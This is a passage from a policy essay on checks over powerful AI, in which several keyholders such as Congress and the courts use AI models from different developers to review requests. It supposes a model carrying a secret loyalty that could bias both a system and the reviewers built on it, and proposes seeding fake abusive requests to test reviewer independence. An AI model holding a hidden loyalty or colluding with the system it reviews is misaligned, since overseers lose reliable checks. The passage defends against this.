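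But if every keyholder asked the same model whether to approve a request, their judgements would be almost the same, as in the right-hand column of the table. The problem would be worse if the system under review were built on that model, because a secret loyalty could affect both the system and its reviewers. Congress and the courts should therefore use models from different developers, and neither should rely only on the developer whose system it is judging. A single national project might leave them without a comparable second model, which is another argument for keeping several projects.

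Keyholders shouldn't need the president's permission to use their models. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 in June 2026, an allied keyholder that relied on it would have immediately lost the model it used for review. Congress could avoid such dependence on the executive by buying its own computers and keeping a copy of a model that it can run without the developer. The copy would gradually fall behind the executive's models, but Congress could still use it to catch many problems, since checking a result is often easier than producing it.

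Governments could measure some of this independence in advance. An auditor could mix 100 fake abusive requests in with real ones. If two independent keyholders each approved 10 of the fakes, only about one would get both approvals. If eight got both, the second keyholder would be adding very little protection. The test wouldn't recreate political pressure, such as a call from an angry president, but it would identify keyholders who make the same mistakes even without pressure.
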